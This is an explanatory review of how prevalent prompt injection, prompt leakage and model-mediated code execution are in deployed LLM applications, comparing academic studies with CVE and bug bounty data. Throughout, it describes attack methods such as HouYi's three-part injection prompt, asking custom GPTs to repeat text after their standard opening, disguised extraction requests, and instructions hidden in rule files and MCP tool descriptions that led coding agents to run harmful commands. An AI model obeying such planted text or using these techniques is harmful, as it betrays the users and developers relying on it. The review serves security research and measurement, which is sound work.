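# Measuring vulnerabilities in deployed LLM-integrated applications: academic studies compared with CVE and bug bounty data

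## What counts as a vulnerable LLM-integrated application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM-integrated application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the reply, either by showing it to a user or by acting on it. Customer-service chatbots, writing assistants, coding tools and programs that answer questions about company data are examples. The model often runs on another company's servers, so the application's developer mainly controls what is sent to the model and how the reply is used.

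Since 2023, security researchers have tried to measure what share of LLM-integrated applications an attacker can subvert. Their estimates range from under 2% to over 80%, while public databases of software flaws contain few that involve a language model. The word "vulnerable" has very different meanings across these counts. One small application can illustrate most of these meanings.

### One request through a spreadsheet application

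Suppose a company runs a website where staff upload a sales spreadsheet and ask questions about it in plain English. A manager asks which region sold the most in March. The browser sends the question to the company's server, which inserts it into a prompt template that the developer wrote in advance. The template also contains the column names, a few sample rows, and an instruction to write a short Python program that computes the answer. The server sends the completed prompt to the model, which returns a few lines of Python that add up March sales by region. The server runs that code on the spreadsheet and sends the result to the manager's browser.

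This design is common. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe the same sequence in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* and trace it through a ready-made component of LangChain, a popular framework for building LLM-integrated applications. PandasAI, an open-source library for asking questions about data in ordinary language, works in much the same way.

The weak point is that the model receives the developer's instructions, the manager's question and the contents of the cells as one stretch of text. Developers can label the parts, and model makers train their models to respect the labels, but nothing guarantees that a model will follow the developer's instructions and treat the rest as data.

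Direct prompt injection exploits this through the question box. The user types something that makes the model depart from the developer's instructions and write, for example, a poem or a program unrelated to the sales table. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the application reads. A supplier who fills in the "comments" column could plant a sentence there. When the manager later uploads the file and asks an ordinary question, the template copies the sample rows into the prompt, and the model acts on the supplier's sentence. The manager is the victim in this case, whereas in direct injection the person typing is the attacker.

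Jailbreaking overlaps with both. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "jailbreaking" for getting a model to violate safety policies, and reserves "prompt injection" for getting a model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions.

Prompt leakage happens when the application reveals the hidden instructions its developer gave the model, here the template. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a leaked prompt with only general guidance may do little harm, while one that contains passwords, private data or a proprietary method is a real breach. A simple count of leaks includes both kinds, so it doesn't measure how many were serious.

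Unsafe output handling lets an attacker who controls only text trigger actions, because the application passes the model's output to code, a database, a file path or a browser without adequate checks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls this improper output handling and lists the usual consequences in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. Output that goes straight into a command shell lets an attacker run commands, and output that a browser interprets can run scripts on a victim's page. Output used as a database query or file path can reach records or files the user should never see.

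The spreadsheet application has to run generated code to answer questions, but running it with the server's full privileges would be a mistake. An attacker who can steer the model would then have remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run code of their choosing on the application's server from outside. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, gives the example of a web calculator with the same design, where the generated program might encrypt a connected database or send its contents to the attacker. The PandasAI library actually had this flaw. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), it implicitly trusted whatever code its agent generated.

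The developer could instead run the generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection and no files except the spreadsheet. The injection would still make the model write what the attacker wants, but the attacker would gain very little. The application would then be vulnerable by the standard of a researcher who tests for prompt injection, but safe by the standard of one who tests for RCE.

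Newer applications let the model take more kinds of action. An AI agent is an application in which the model chooses actions over several steps, typically by calling tools, for example to search files, send email or change a database. The agent may get these tools from an MCP server, a program that offers tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. It may also load an agent skill, a package of instructions and scripts for a task. If the spreadsheet application were given an email tool, the supplier's planted sentence could cause it to send the sales figures to a stranger without generating any code.

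### Sources, sinks and taint paths

Researchers who read source code look for these problems with taint analysis, a technique that predates LLMs. A source is a place where untrusted data enters a program. A sink is a sensitive function that the data might reach, such as one that runs Python code, and the taint path is the route between the two. A sanitiser is a check on that path that makes the data harmless, so a path with an effective sanitiser is not a flaw.

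In the spreadsheet application, untrusted data enters through the question box and the uploaded cells, passes through the template and the model, and reaches the function that executes the reply. A conventional scanner tends to stop tracking the data at the model, because no code it can read connects the prompt to the answer. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues solve this by treating the model's output as the source and following it forward to the sink. Their tool separately checks whether an outsider can influence the prompt. It drops the path if the developer wrote the entire prompt in advance, with no place for a question or outside data.

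### Model-mediated and conventional flaws

The same product can also have flaws unrelated to its model. Suppose the upload page accepts a file name that points outside the upload folder, so a visitor can overwrite other files on the server. This is a conventional flaw. Web developers have made this mistake for decades, and removing the model would not fix it. A model-mediated vulnerability is one that an attacker can exploit only if the model acts.

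Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, draw this line by reconstructing the attack and asking whether the model has to take part. The model can take part by writing code or a query that the application executes, by choosing a tool or its settings, or by producing output that other software displays or parses unsafely. One of their examples is close to the spreadsheet case. In Langroid, a framework for building agents, an attacker could induce the model to write a table calculation that ran commands on the host machine. Their counterexample is a flaw in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running models, that let a malicious model file execute code when someone loaded it. This flaw is also in AI software, but it is not model-mediated, because the code could run before the model produced any output.

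Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use a broader definition. They include flaws that LLMs only amplify, and count a classical database injection if a model writes the query or untrusted database content enters a prompt. The stricter test is better for comparing studies with public records because it gives a yes or no for each attack. However, the categories that Ma and colleagues use all end with software doing something with the model's output, so they have no obvious place for a chatbot that only recites its hidden prompt, which many tests of live products count as a vulnerability.

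### How a prevalence figure is built

Prevalence is the share of a defined set of applications that has a defined flaw:

prevalence = positives ÷ applications tested

The arithmetic is trivial. The difficulty lies in what goes above and below the line.

The population is the set of applications the researcher wants to describe, perhaps every public website that answers questions about uploaded data. Nobody has a list of those, so researchers work from a sampling frame, a list they can obtain, such as an online directory, an app store or the repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. The choice of frame affects the result. He and colleagues, for instance, kept only repositories that at least 50 GitHub users had marked with a star, which leaves out most hobby projects and abandoned experiments. Liu and colleagues built a tool called LLMSmith that first finds dangerous functions in frameworks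 and then collects applications likely to be affected by them. That is a sensible way to find flaws, but the percentage of vulnerable applications in such a list describes only applications that already looked risky.

Whether an application counts as vulnerable also depends on what the researchers try and how often. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeating an attack makes at least one success more likely. If an attack works one time in five and the attempts are independent, a researcher who tries it once has a 20% chance of recording a success. A researcher who tries it five times on the same application and counts any success has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). For the same reason, the share of attempts that succeed differs from the share of applications that are successfully attacked.

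The success criterion is the rule for calling a result positive. For the spreadsheet application, it could be an off-topic reply, a copy of the template, or a file read from elsewhere on the server. A model can invent plausible instructions, so an apparent copy of the template may not be real unless the researcher can compare it with the actual text or repeatedly gets the same wording.

Studies also differ in how far they follow up a suspicion:

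- **Flagged:** a tool reports a flaw. A scanner finds a path from the model's reply to the function that runs code.
- **Confirmed:** a person judges the report true. This may be one of the researchers or the software's maintainer, and the maintainer's word usually carries more weight because a maintainer knows how people deploy the program.
- **Exploited:** someone carries out the attack end to end, for instance by making the server run a harmless test program.

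Scanners tend to flag too many applications because they miss safeguards that operate only when the program runs, but they can also overlook flaws. Researchers can correct the count if they have good estimates of both errors. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 applications, manual code review confirms the flaw in half of those, and the scanner is known to catch two thirds of the applications that have the flaw. The 50 confirmed cases then imply about 75 flawed applications, or 7.5%.

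Exploited counts provide the best evidence that an individual flaw is real, but they tend to understate how many there are. As Liu and colleagues note, random model replies, filters, process isolation and network restrictions can all hinder an attack. A failed attempt may mean the application is safe or the attacker gave up too soon. Maintainer confirmations have a similar gap, since a maintainer who never answers has neither confirmed nor refuted the reported flaw.

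Small samples add uncertainty of their own. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, whose lead authors merely share surnames with those of the LLMSmith paper, reported 31 of 36 applications as susceptible, which is 86%. A confidence interval gives the range of true shares that fit such a result reasonably well. The Wilson method computes it from the observed share p and the number tested n:

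(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the usual 95% interval, z is 1.96. For 31 of 36, the interval runs from roughly 71% to 94%. The other rows below are invented to show how the interval changes with sample size.

| Positives / tested | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 / 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 31 / 36 | 86% | 71% to 94% |
| 310 / 360 | 86% | 82% to 89% |
| 3,100 / 3,600 | 86% | 85% to 87% |

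The method also gives sensible results at the extremes. A study that tested 36 applications and found no flaws could not rule out a true rate of nearly 10%. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, and only if the researchers drew at random from their sampling frame. If they hand-picked applications they suspected were vulnerable, even a narrow interval would not show how common flaws are across the frame.

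### The public records

A CVE number (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifies one publicly disclosed flaw, a CWE number (Common Weakness Enumeration) identifies a type of mistake, and a GHSA number identifies an entry in GitHub's database of security advisories. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope.

One flaw can have several identifiers, and anyone who adds up entries across databases without matching them will count that flaw more than once. The PandasAI flaw, for example, is listed in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) under *CVE-2024-12366 Detail* and also has the GitHub advisory number GHSA-vv2h-2w3q-3fx7. *PandasAI interactive prompt function Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2025), a record in the OSV database of open-source flaws, links the two identifiers.

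In July 2024 MITRE added *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", to its list of weakness types. It covers products that call a generative AI component whose output they cannot directly control and then fail to check that output adequately against their security, content or privacy policy. MITRE discourages analysts from applying the label to real vulnerabilities, because the entry may change and people often misread it, which limits its use for finding model-mediated flaws in the records. MITRE suggests older labels instead: CWE-94 (code injection) where generated output goes directly into something that executes code, CWE-77 (command injection) for most cases of prompt injection, and CWE-116 where the product should have encoded or escaped the output.

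An analyst who follows this advice will file the spreadsheet application's flaw under CWE-94, alongside code injection flaws in programs that don't contain a model. The GCVE vulnerability database's page for the new label, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, lists only three vulnerabilities. To find the rest, researchers have to read each record and work out whether a model was involved.

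## Prompt injection tests on live commercial applications

The figure of 31 susceptible applications out of 36 comes from the first systematic attempt to attack LLM-integrated commercial products open to the public. Liu and colleagues carried it out in 2023 with a tool they named HouYi. Like ordinary customers, they could send text to a product and read the reply, but they could not see its code, its hidden instructions or which model it used. So they tested only direct prompt injection, and did not cover instructions planted in web pages or files, or conventional flaws in the products' websites.

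### Why the known attacks mostly failed

Before building HouYi, the team tried existing attacks on ten commercial applications from SuperTools, an online directory of AI products. They chose two each from chatbots, writing assistants, coding assistants, business analysis and creative generation. Some attacks just added a command to the input. Others put line breaks or similar characters before the command to make it look separate, or told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The command was to print "hello world", name the capital of the USA, or repeat the hidden prompt. The team tried each combination five times.

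Almost all of the prompt injections failed against the ten applications. The two chatbots obeyed the first two commands every time, but the team concedes that chatbots are meant to answer questions. One coding assistant printed "hello world" in four of five tries, but inside a snippet of web page code, which is close to what it normally produces. None of the ten applications repeated its hidden prompt.

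Liu and colleagues give three reasons:

- **Input as data.** Many applications analyse what the user types and never treat it as a request. One product, which the paper calls DecisionAI (most of the names are pseudonyms), rewords a decision the user is considering and lists its pros and cons. When the team told it to print "hello world", it reworded the command and analysed that.
- **Fixed formats.** Some applications accept or display only text in a certain form, so a hijacked reply never reaches the screen.
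- **Several steps with a time limit.** A manipulated reply can take so long to generate that the application gives up on it.

These look like side effects of ordinary product design. An attacker who works out the design can plan around them, and HouYi automates that.

### How HouYi builds an attack

HouYi is based on SQL injection, in which an attacker's text ends the developer's database command so that the database reads the rest of the text as a new command. HouYi tries to do the same in ordinary language, with a three-part prompt. The framework is a request of the kind the application expects, which keeps the output in its usual format. The separator makes the model treat the earlier task as finished. The disruptor is the attacker's instruction, worded to fit the application's limits on length and format.

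HouYi first sends the application example questions from the application's documentation. A second language model reads the answers and infers what the application is for, what sort of input it takes and whether its replies follow a pattern. HouYi then writes the three parts, sends them and uses the second model to judge whether the attack worked. It rewrites the framework and separator until an attack succeeds, then reuses them for the next malicious request.

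The separator can use special characters, a switch from one language to another, or a sentence that wraps up the earlier task, such as a request to explain the previous answer. The team also ran HouYi with each kind of separator alone. Special characters worked on the fewest applications and wrap-up sentences on the most, while language switching worked on one application where the other two failed.

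### What the 31 successes consist of

For the main test, the team added 26 more applications from SuperTools that were open to users and actually used an LLM. They tested each application with five malicious requests: repeat the hidden prompt, write a sorting program, add a set word to the end of the reply, write a spam email, and persuade users to give their ages. They ran each attack prompt five times and checked the results by hand. An application counted as vulnerable if any request succeeded even once.

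That rule sounds lenient, but it made little difference. Of the 31 vulnerable applications, 27 succumbed on all five tries of every request for which the paper gives a score. The other four still succumbed at least once to every request except, in one case, the request for the hidden prompt. Some of this consistency comes from the method, since HouYi keeps adjusting its prompt until something works. Still, demanding more successes per application would barely move the total. A different definition of success would move it a lot:

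| What counts as a positive | Applications out of 36 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs any of the five requests | 31 | 86% | 71% to 94% |
| Reveals its hidden prompt | 13 | 36% | 22% to 52% |
| Vendor confirms a vulnerability | 10 | 28% | 16% to 44% |

The leakage figure is hard to interpret because the results table doesn't show how many of the other 18 vulnerable applications had no hidden prompt to leak and how many kept theirs secret. All 18 are marked with a dash, meaning "not applicable", and the paper explains that some products had no conventional hidden prompt. But the five resistant applications have the same dash, even though the team tried attacks on them and failed. The leakage rate among applications that had a hidden prompt could therefore be well above 36%. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026)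 focuses on prompt leakage at scale, with a sample of 1,200 applications on six platforms.

The team relied on vendors to confirm that the leaked prompts were real and not invented by the model. Vendors confirmed a vulnerability in nine of the 13 leaking applications, but the table doesn't specify which vulnerability. The best-documented case is Writesonic, a writing assistant with over 200,000 active users. Its leaked instructions told the bot to favour the company and always recommend its products in comparisons. The instructions are mildly embarrassing but contain no passwords or customer data. The team argued that a competitor could use the leaked text to copy the product, and they built a replica that gave very similar answers. But their example question asked about the capital of the USA, which almost any model would answer in the same way. Writesonic's developers confirmed the leak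 and its possible consequences.

Five applications resisted every request. Three (for storytelling, start-up websites and copywriting) used specialised models that do one kind of task, so there was no general-purpose model to hijack. A learning game parsed, refined and reformatted the model's output before showing it. The fifth, a meditation guide, passed text to a speech model, and the team thought a more carefully designed prompt might have worked. None of these explanations involves a defence against prompt injection. The team also tried six common defences, such as enclosing the user's text in tags or asking a second model to screen it. They report that HouYi got past all six, but give no success rates.

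### Whether unintended use is a security flaw

The 86% figure includes applications that did nothing worse than write a sorting program for someone who asked for one. Liu and colleagues defend counting this on grounds of cost. Their example is Parea, a free tool that improved users' prompts for ChatGPT. Parea paid for every token, the fragment of a word by which model providers charge. At the rate limit of 90,000 tokens a minute and a price of $0.002 per thousand, an attacker could cost Parea $259.20 a day:

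90 × $0.002 × 1,440 minutes = $259.20

The arithmetic is right for someone who uses the full limit around the clock, but that person would cost the company just as much by submitting genuine prompts for Parea to improve. The loss comes from free, unmetered access, and a usage cap would fix it. Injection does make the abuse more attractive, because many more people would like a free general-purpose model than thousands of improved prompts. That makes it a business problem worth fixing, although generating a single sorting program costs a fraction of a cent.

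A stronger objection is that these attacks have no victim apart from the vendor, because the person who receives the spam email is the one who asked for it. Work on web security partly supports this. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model usually passes the attacker's influence to another component that trusts its output, rather than creating a vulnerability itself. In one of their examples, a flaw in DeepSeek's chat service, a crafted prompt made the model produce a script, and the chat page ran it in the browser, where it could read the user's login token. If the page had displayed the script as plain text, the injection would have done no damage. By this reasoning, most of the 31 successes complete only the first step of an attack.

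If a user can override the developer's instructions, the developer can't rely on those instructions to control the model once the application gains an email tool or starts reading strangers' web pages. Ten vendors accepted the reports, and Parea's developers said they were already working on the problem. It seems fair to call overridable instructions a weakness, and to call them a vulnerability only where overriding them exposes something or harms someone.

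Even as a measure of weakness, the count is slightly too high. It includes the two chatbots from the pilot, which were meant to answer arbitrary questions. Excluding them hardly changes the result, leaving 29 of 34 applications, or 85%. But the sample also contains other conversational products, including one described as a companion and another that answers questions on various topics. Writing a short program on request may not be a misuse of those products.

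### Applications rebuilt from their prompts

The abstract of *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 37 real-world applications and 143,745 queries, but the team attacked no live products, to avoid harming them. Thirty of the 37 are the hidden instructions of GPTs, custom chatbots that people build on OpenAI's platform, which the team drew at random from a public collection of more than 200. The other seven are standard laboratory tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction.

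The researchers rebuilt each application by giving its instructions and a sample user question to a model they chose (Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x22B or GPT-4o-mini). They then added an injected task, which is something the attacker wants done, and an attack instruction to make the model do it. Of the 185 injected tasks, 86 broke no usage policy (for example, advertising a discount) and 99 did (for example, helping with fraud). Of the 21 attack instructions, five were simple, such as claiming that the original task is complete, and 16 were complex, including elaborate role-play and a string of characters optimised by computer. Each model apparently received 143,745 queries, the product of 37 applications, 185 tasks and 21 instructions.

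An attack succeeded if the reply addressed the injected task and did not refuse it. GPT-4o-mini made that judgement, with 92% accuracy on a hand-labelled test set. Two kinds of application, two kinds of task and two kinds of instruction make eight settings. The success rates below are averages over the three models:

| Injected task and attack instruction | Real GPT instructions | Laboratory tasks |
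|---|---|---|
| Permitted task, simple attack | 62.3% | 36.8% |
| Permitted task, complex attack | 42.7% | 18.0% |
| Prohibited task, simple attack | 17.4% | 9.6% |
| Prohibited task, complex attack | 11.2% | 4.7% |

These are shares of attempts, whereas HouYi's 86% is a share of applications.

Instructions from real applications were more vulnerable than the laboratory ones in every row of the table, which Cui and colleagues attribute to how open-ended they are. The most vulnerable application on Llama 3 was a chatbot that plays an anime girlfriend and places no limits on the subject. When its user asked about favourite anime and the injected text asked about electric car sales, the chatbot talked about cars. The laboratory spam detector could answer only "spam" or "not spam", and attacks on it succeeded about 6% of the time. One real GPT with a similarly narrow job, converting web commands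 into a fixed format, also had a low rate. The gap therefore seems to depend more on how open-ended the task is than on whether the application is real. A sample of narrow business tools might have produced results much closer to the laboratory figures.

The team looked for a mechanism by measuring how much of Llama 3's attention stayed on the original instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without an attack, the score was 0.69 for the real instructions and 0.63 for the laboratory tasks. Under attack, both fell to almost the same level, so the score for the real instructions fell further. But the measure fits badly with the other main result, that complex attacks succeeded less often than simple ones, because complex attacks drew more attention away, leaving scores of about 0.37 against 0.49.

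On Llama 3, simple attacks succeeded 40% of the time and complex ones 25%. The team's explanation is that complex attacks resemble the jailbreaks that models learn to refuse in safety training, while simple ones look like ordinary user input. This is plausible, but the choice of attacks probably contributed to the gap. Several of the complex instructions come from Tensor Trust, an online prompt injection game, and tell the model to print the wording of the task, but the judging rules count a reply that only repeats the task as a failed attack.

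At the other extreme, one of the "simple attacks" just adds the injected task to the input, without any trick. This worked 39% of the time on GPT-5-mini, which the team tested later. Most chatbot makers want a model to carry out an extra request in its input if the user wrote it. Doing so is a hijacking only if the text came from someone else, as the experiment assumes. This is another form of the problem with HouYi's chatbots.

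The 2023 study found the reverse, with plain attacks mostly failing in its pilot and HouYi's more elaborate ones succeeding in the main test. The two results are compatible because the live products reworded inputs, enforced formats and cut off slow replies, while the rebuilt ones had no such software around the model. HouYi also tailored each attack to its target, whereas the complex attacks in the later study were mostly general-purpose templates.

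The team then tested seven defences, using one injected task of each of 37 types. The results on Llama 3 were:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Instruction to ignore unrelated requests | 24.3% |
| Rewording the input with another model | 23.1% |
| Marking every word of outside text with a symbol | 19.9% |
| InjecGuard, a separate filter | 19.3% |
| SecAlign, extra training of the model | 8.3% |
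| StruQ, extra training of the model | 0.5% |
| Encoding outside text in base64 | 0.1% |

The most effective defence made the application useless much of the time, because Llama 3 often failed to decode the text and produced meaningless replies. InjecGuard caught nearly all attacks for most attack instructions, but for four of them it missed more than 70%. StruQ looks best overall, although it and SecAlign need access to the model's weights, which developers using a closed model don't have. SecAlign also failed in odd cases. When the attack included a long run of one repeated character, it answered most grammar correction requests with repetitive gibberish.

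A plain instruction to ignore unrelated requests cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 19% to 6% but had little effect on Llama 3, so the value of a simple defence depends heavily on the model. Newer models are not necessarily safer. Without defences, attacks succeeded 24% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 17% on the older GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini refused most prohibited tasks but carried out 43% of the permitted ones.

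### AI coding tools

Most of the recent tests of named products have targeted coding assistants. These tools can read files and run commands on a developer's computer, so there is much less doubt that a successful injection matters.

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025; not the HouYi team) tested the code editor Cursor and GitHub Copilot, an assistant that runs inside the editor Visual Studio Code. They hid instructions in rule files, which developers often download to tell an assistant how to write code. Their tool, AIShellJack, had 314 hidden instructions based on a public library of attack techniques. When Cursor chose the model automatically, 67% to 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the software project. In a comparison of editors and models on one project, the success rate ranged from 41% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83% for Cursor's automatic setting.

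These percentages are the shares of attacks that succeeded, and both products tested were vulnerable. The team had switched on automatic approval for all commands, which many developers do, though cautious ones avoid it, and ran each test only once. They counted commands that ran without achieving their full effect as successes, but a manual check found that about 90% of the successes had achieved it.

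Approval prompts might not help much. In a further test, the team told Cursor to write the harmful commands into a program file, where they would run whenever the developer next ran the program, and the file contained harmful code in 277 of 314 cases. In a set of 20 attacks, removing the heading that called the hidden task a compulsory first step cut the successes from 15 to one or none. The advantage of plain wording in rebuilt chatbots therefore doesn't carry over to coding tools. A later article on AIShellJack, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), lists the same versions of Cursor and Copilot, so it does not appear to be a retest.

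In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested more products with far fewer attacks. In November 2025 they connected seven development tools to a malicious MCP server that hid instructions in its tool descriptions. The four instructions were to read sensitive files, log everything the user did, display a disguised phishing link, and download and run a script. Of the 28 results, the team rated 16 safe, seven partial and five unsafe. Four of the unsafe results came from Cursor and one from Cline, an assistant for Visual Studio Code.

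These results could be reported as two vulnerable products out of seven or as seven out of seven, since every product had at least one result short of safe. The ratings are also rough. Cursor and Cline ran the script only when the user explicitly told them to, and two of the safe ratings went to terminal programs that can't display a disguised link. Much of the protection came from the model rather than the product around it, so the ranking of products is partly a ranking of models. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often refused the hidden instructions, while Cursor used a mix of models.

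*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) tested agents that automatically review proposed code changes on GitHub. The researchers created temporary repositories, installed published workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, and submitted malicious changes as an outsider would. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack. In the most serious attacks, the outsider's change included a configuration file, which the agent loaded as if the repository's owner had written it. The researchers studied only setups that run without human approval, and they changed Gemini's default trigger so that outside contributions could reach the repository's secrets. A GitHub search returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to the Claude agent, but the count doesn't show how many run under such exposed conditions.

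The same study has the best evidence on whether a rebuilt or simulated application can stand in for a live one. Isbarov and colleagues tried 69 routes of attack on GitHub and compared the results with those from three widely used simulators. Fourteen of the attacks worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, the best of the simulators, correctly predicted four of these successes and wrongly predicted eight others. The other two simulators missed all 14. One real attack read an access token that GitHub's software had saved in a settings file, and the simulators had no such file. The simulators were not designed for this purpose, so the comparison is harsh. Still, it shows that leaving out the software around a model can make a test both miss attacks that work and predict success for attacks that fail, which is a reason for caution about the rebuilt GPTs too.

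### Whether anyone has repeated the 2023 test

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 36-application test on current models. Outsiders couldn't repeat it exactly, because the paper names only Notion, Parea and Writesonic and disguises the rest. Liu and colleagues warned that their findings might stop being reproducible as products and models changed. The 86% is best read as a figure for 2023.

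The later studies also don't show whether the rate has fallen. On GPT-5-mini, attacks on the 30 real GPT instructions succeeded 28% of the time, but this isn't comparable with HouYi's 86%, which is the share of applications where at least one attack succeeded. Each of the 30 applications faced 3,885 combinations of task and attack instruction, so probably all of them would count as vulnerable by HouYi's measure.

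## Tests of custom chatbots in app stores

Testing with HouYi required studying each product separately, because each had its own interface and format. Chatbot app stores remove most of that work. OpenAI launched custom chatbots called GPTs in November 2023. Users build them by writing instructions, uploading reference files and switching on tools, and had made about three million by January 2024, when OpenAI opened the GPT Store to list them. All GPTs use the same chat interface, so one script can send the same message to thousands of them. The store and several independent directories also give researchers lists to sample from. Registries of agent skills later offered the same advantages.

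The hidden instructions in GPTs, usually called the system prompt, start with a standard opening, "You are a 'GPT'". An attacker who knows this can ask the chatbot to repeat everything from those words onward.

### The first two years

Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tested 16 GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 from an online directory. They allowed three tries per attack and counted any success. Where a builder had uploaded files, they tried to get those too. Their results depend slightly on whether the GPT had Code Interpreter, a tool that runs Python in a sandbox:

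| GPTs | Prompt extracted | Files leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Without Code Interpreter | 90 of 96 | 10 of 10 |
| With Code Interpreter | 120 of 120 | 14 of 14 |
| All | 210 of 216 (97.2%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |

The file result rests on few cases. Even 24 successes out of 24 are compatible with a true rate of 86%.

Four of the researchers then attacked GPTs that had instructions to refuse such requests, with ten tries each. All four extracted the prompt when Code Interpreter was on, but only one did when it was off. The paper describes the defences as bypassed in every case, which is true only if one success among four attackers counts as a bypass.

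Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, tried to extract the prompts of the 10,000 most-used GPTs, of which 7,706 were still public in February 2024. A direct request worked in 6,733 cases, and repeating it worked in another 148. Asking in English, French and Dutch how to build an identical chatbot added 39 more, for a total of 89.8%. These 39 are doubtful because a chatbot explaining how to copy it may be writing a new prompt rather than revealing its own. The team also tested the 500 most popular GPTs every week from March 2024 and found success rates more than ten points lower, perhaps because the builders of popular GPTs had started to protect their prompts.

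### Whether popular chatbots are safer

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, looked at popularity directly. They took a random 5% of a dataset of GPT listings and had 14,904 left after removing dead links. That is the sample size in the abstract, but they tested only 200 GPTs from each of two categories, "Other" and uncategorised, and their counts by category imply about 4,650 GPTs tested in all. Seven prepared attacks gave these rates:

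| What the attack tried to get | Share of GPTs that complied |
|---|---|
| Instructions for explosives, as part of a role-play | 96.5% |
| The system prompt | 92.9% |
| A phishing email in a bank's name | 91.2% |
| A message luring someone to a fake company login page | 80.1% |
| A program that records keystrokes, as part of a story | 69.5% |
| Names of piracy websites, through an indirect request | 51.4% |
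| A new persona that ignores all rules | 6.0% |

The prompt leakage rate is 92.2% in the abstract but 92.9% in the body of the paper, and the category counts support the second figure. The other six attacks are jailbreaks, which mostly test OpenAI's safety training. Customisation may weaken that training, since none of the eight standard ChatGPT models that the team tried wrote the phishing email. This comparison is weak evidence because it has only one yes-or-no result for each model.

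Ogundoyin and colleagues scored the popularity of GPTs by their conversations, reviews and ratings, then split each category into a top 35%, a middle 30% and a bottom 35%. Depending on the attack and category, success rates ranged from 0.6% to 99.3% in the top group, 2.1% to 99.1% in the middle and 1.9% to 98.2% at the bottom. With ranges this similar, popularity is a poor guide to safety. The researchers conclude that less popular GPTs are more vulnerable, but this is true only in some categories.

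GPTs at the very top of the store may differ from the rest. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, tested the 12 highest-ranked GPTs in each of eight groups. A plain request to repeat the prompt worked on 77 of the 96, or 80.2%. Of the other 19, 16 revealed their prompts when the team put a long series of examples of compliant answers before the request.

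The largest test is in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Xue and two colleagues, 2025), which sampled 10,000 GPTs from three bands of usage. Direct requests for the chatbots' instructions worked on 95.1%. The team then tried disguised requests, such as asking a chatbot to spell-check or translate its instructions, and had to refine many of them by hand. These brought the total to 98.8%.

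| Study | GPTs tested | Effort per GPT | Prompt leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 96 top-ranked | One basic request | 80.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7,706 most used | Direct request twice, then several languages | 89.8% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | About 4,650, mostly random | One prepared prompt | 92.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | 216 from a directory and OpenAI | Up to three tries | 97.2% |
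| Wei and Xue | 10,000 across usage bands | Up to ten tries per phase, then manual work | 98.8% |

The rates rise roughly with the attackers' effort, so some of the differences probably reflect that effort rather than the chatbots themselves. All of the rates are far above the 36% that HouYi recorded, partly because every GPT has a system prompt to leak and a chat window that displays whatever the model writes.

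### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model can invent plausible instructions, so researchers have to check that the leaks they report are real. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier work on leaked files for treating a list of file names as proof of a leak when the model could have made it up.

Wei and Xue's automatic check counted a reply as a leak if it contained the standard opening words. Some of the attack prompts included those same words, so a chatbot could have echoed them and made up the rest. The team therefore attacked 500 of the GPTs again with three different prompts. For about 80% of them, the resulting versions were more than 90% alike on most measures. The team read the others and found that many differed because some replies also included OpenAI's standard text.

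They also built 50 "shadow" GPTs from extracted prompts and asked the originals and the copies the same questions. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the answers scored 0.81 on average, against 0.83 for two answers from the same original. The test isn't very sensitive, though, because copies built from prompts that the team had only pieced together from a chatbot's account of its job still scored 0.77. The shadow GPTs also had the originals' names and descriptions, which alone may produce similar answers.

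Attacking a chatbot whose prompt is already known provides more convincing evidence. Wu and colleagues rebuilt some GPTs from the extracted material, attacked the copies and recovered what they had put in. The result shows that the attack can return real text, but not that it did so every time it was used on GPTs in the store.

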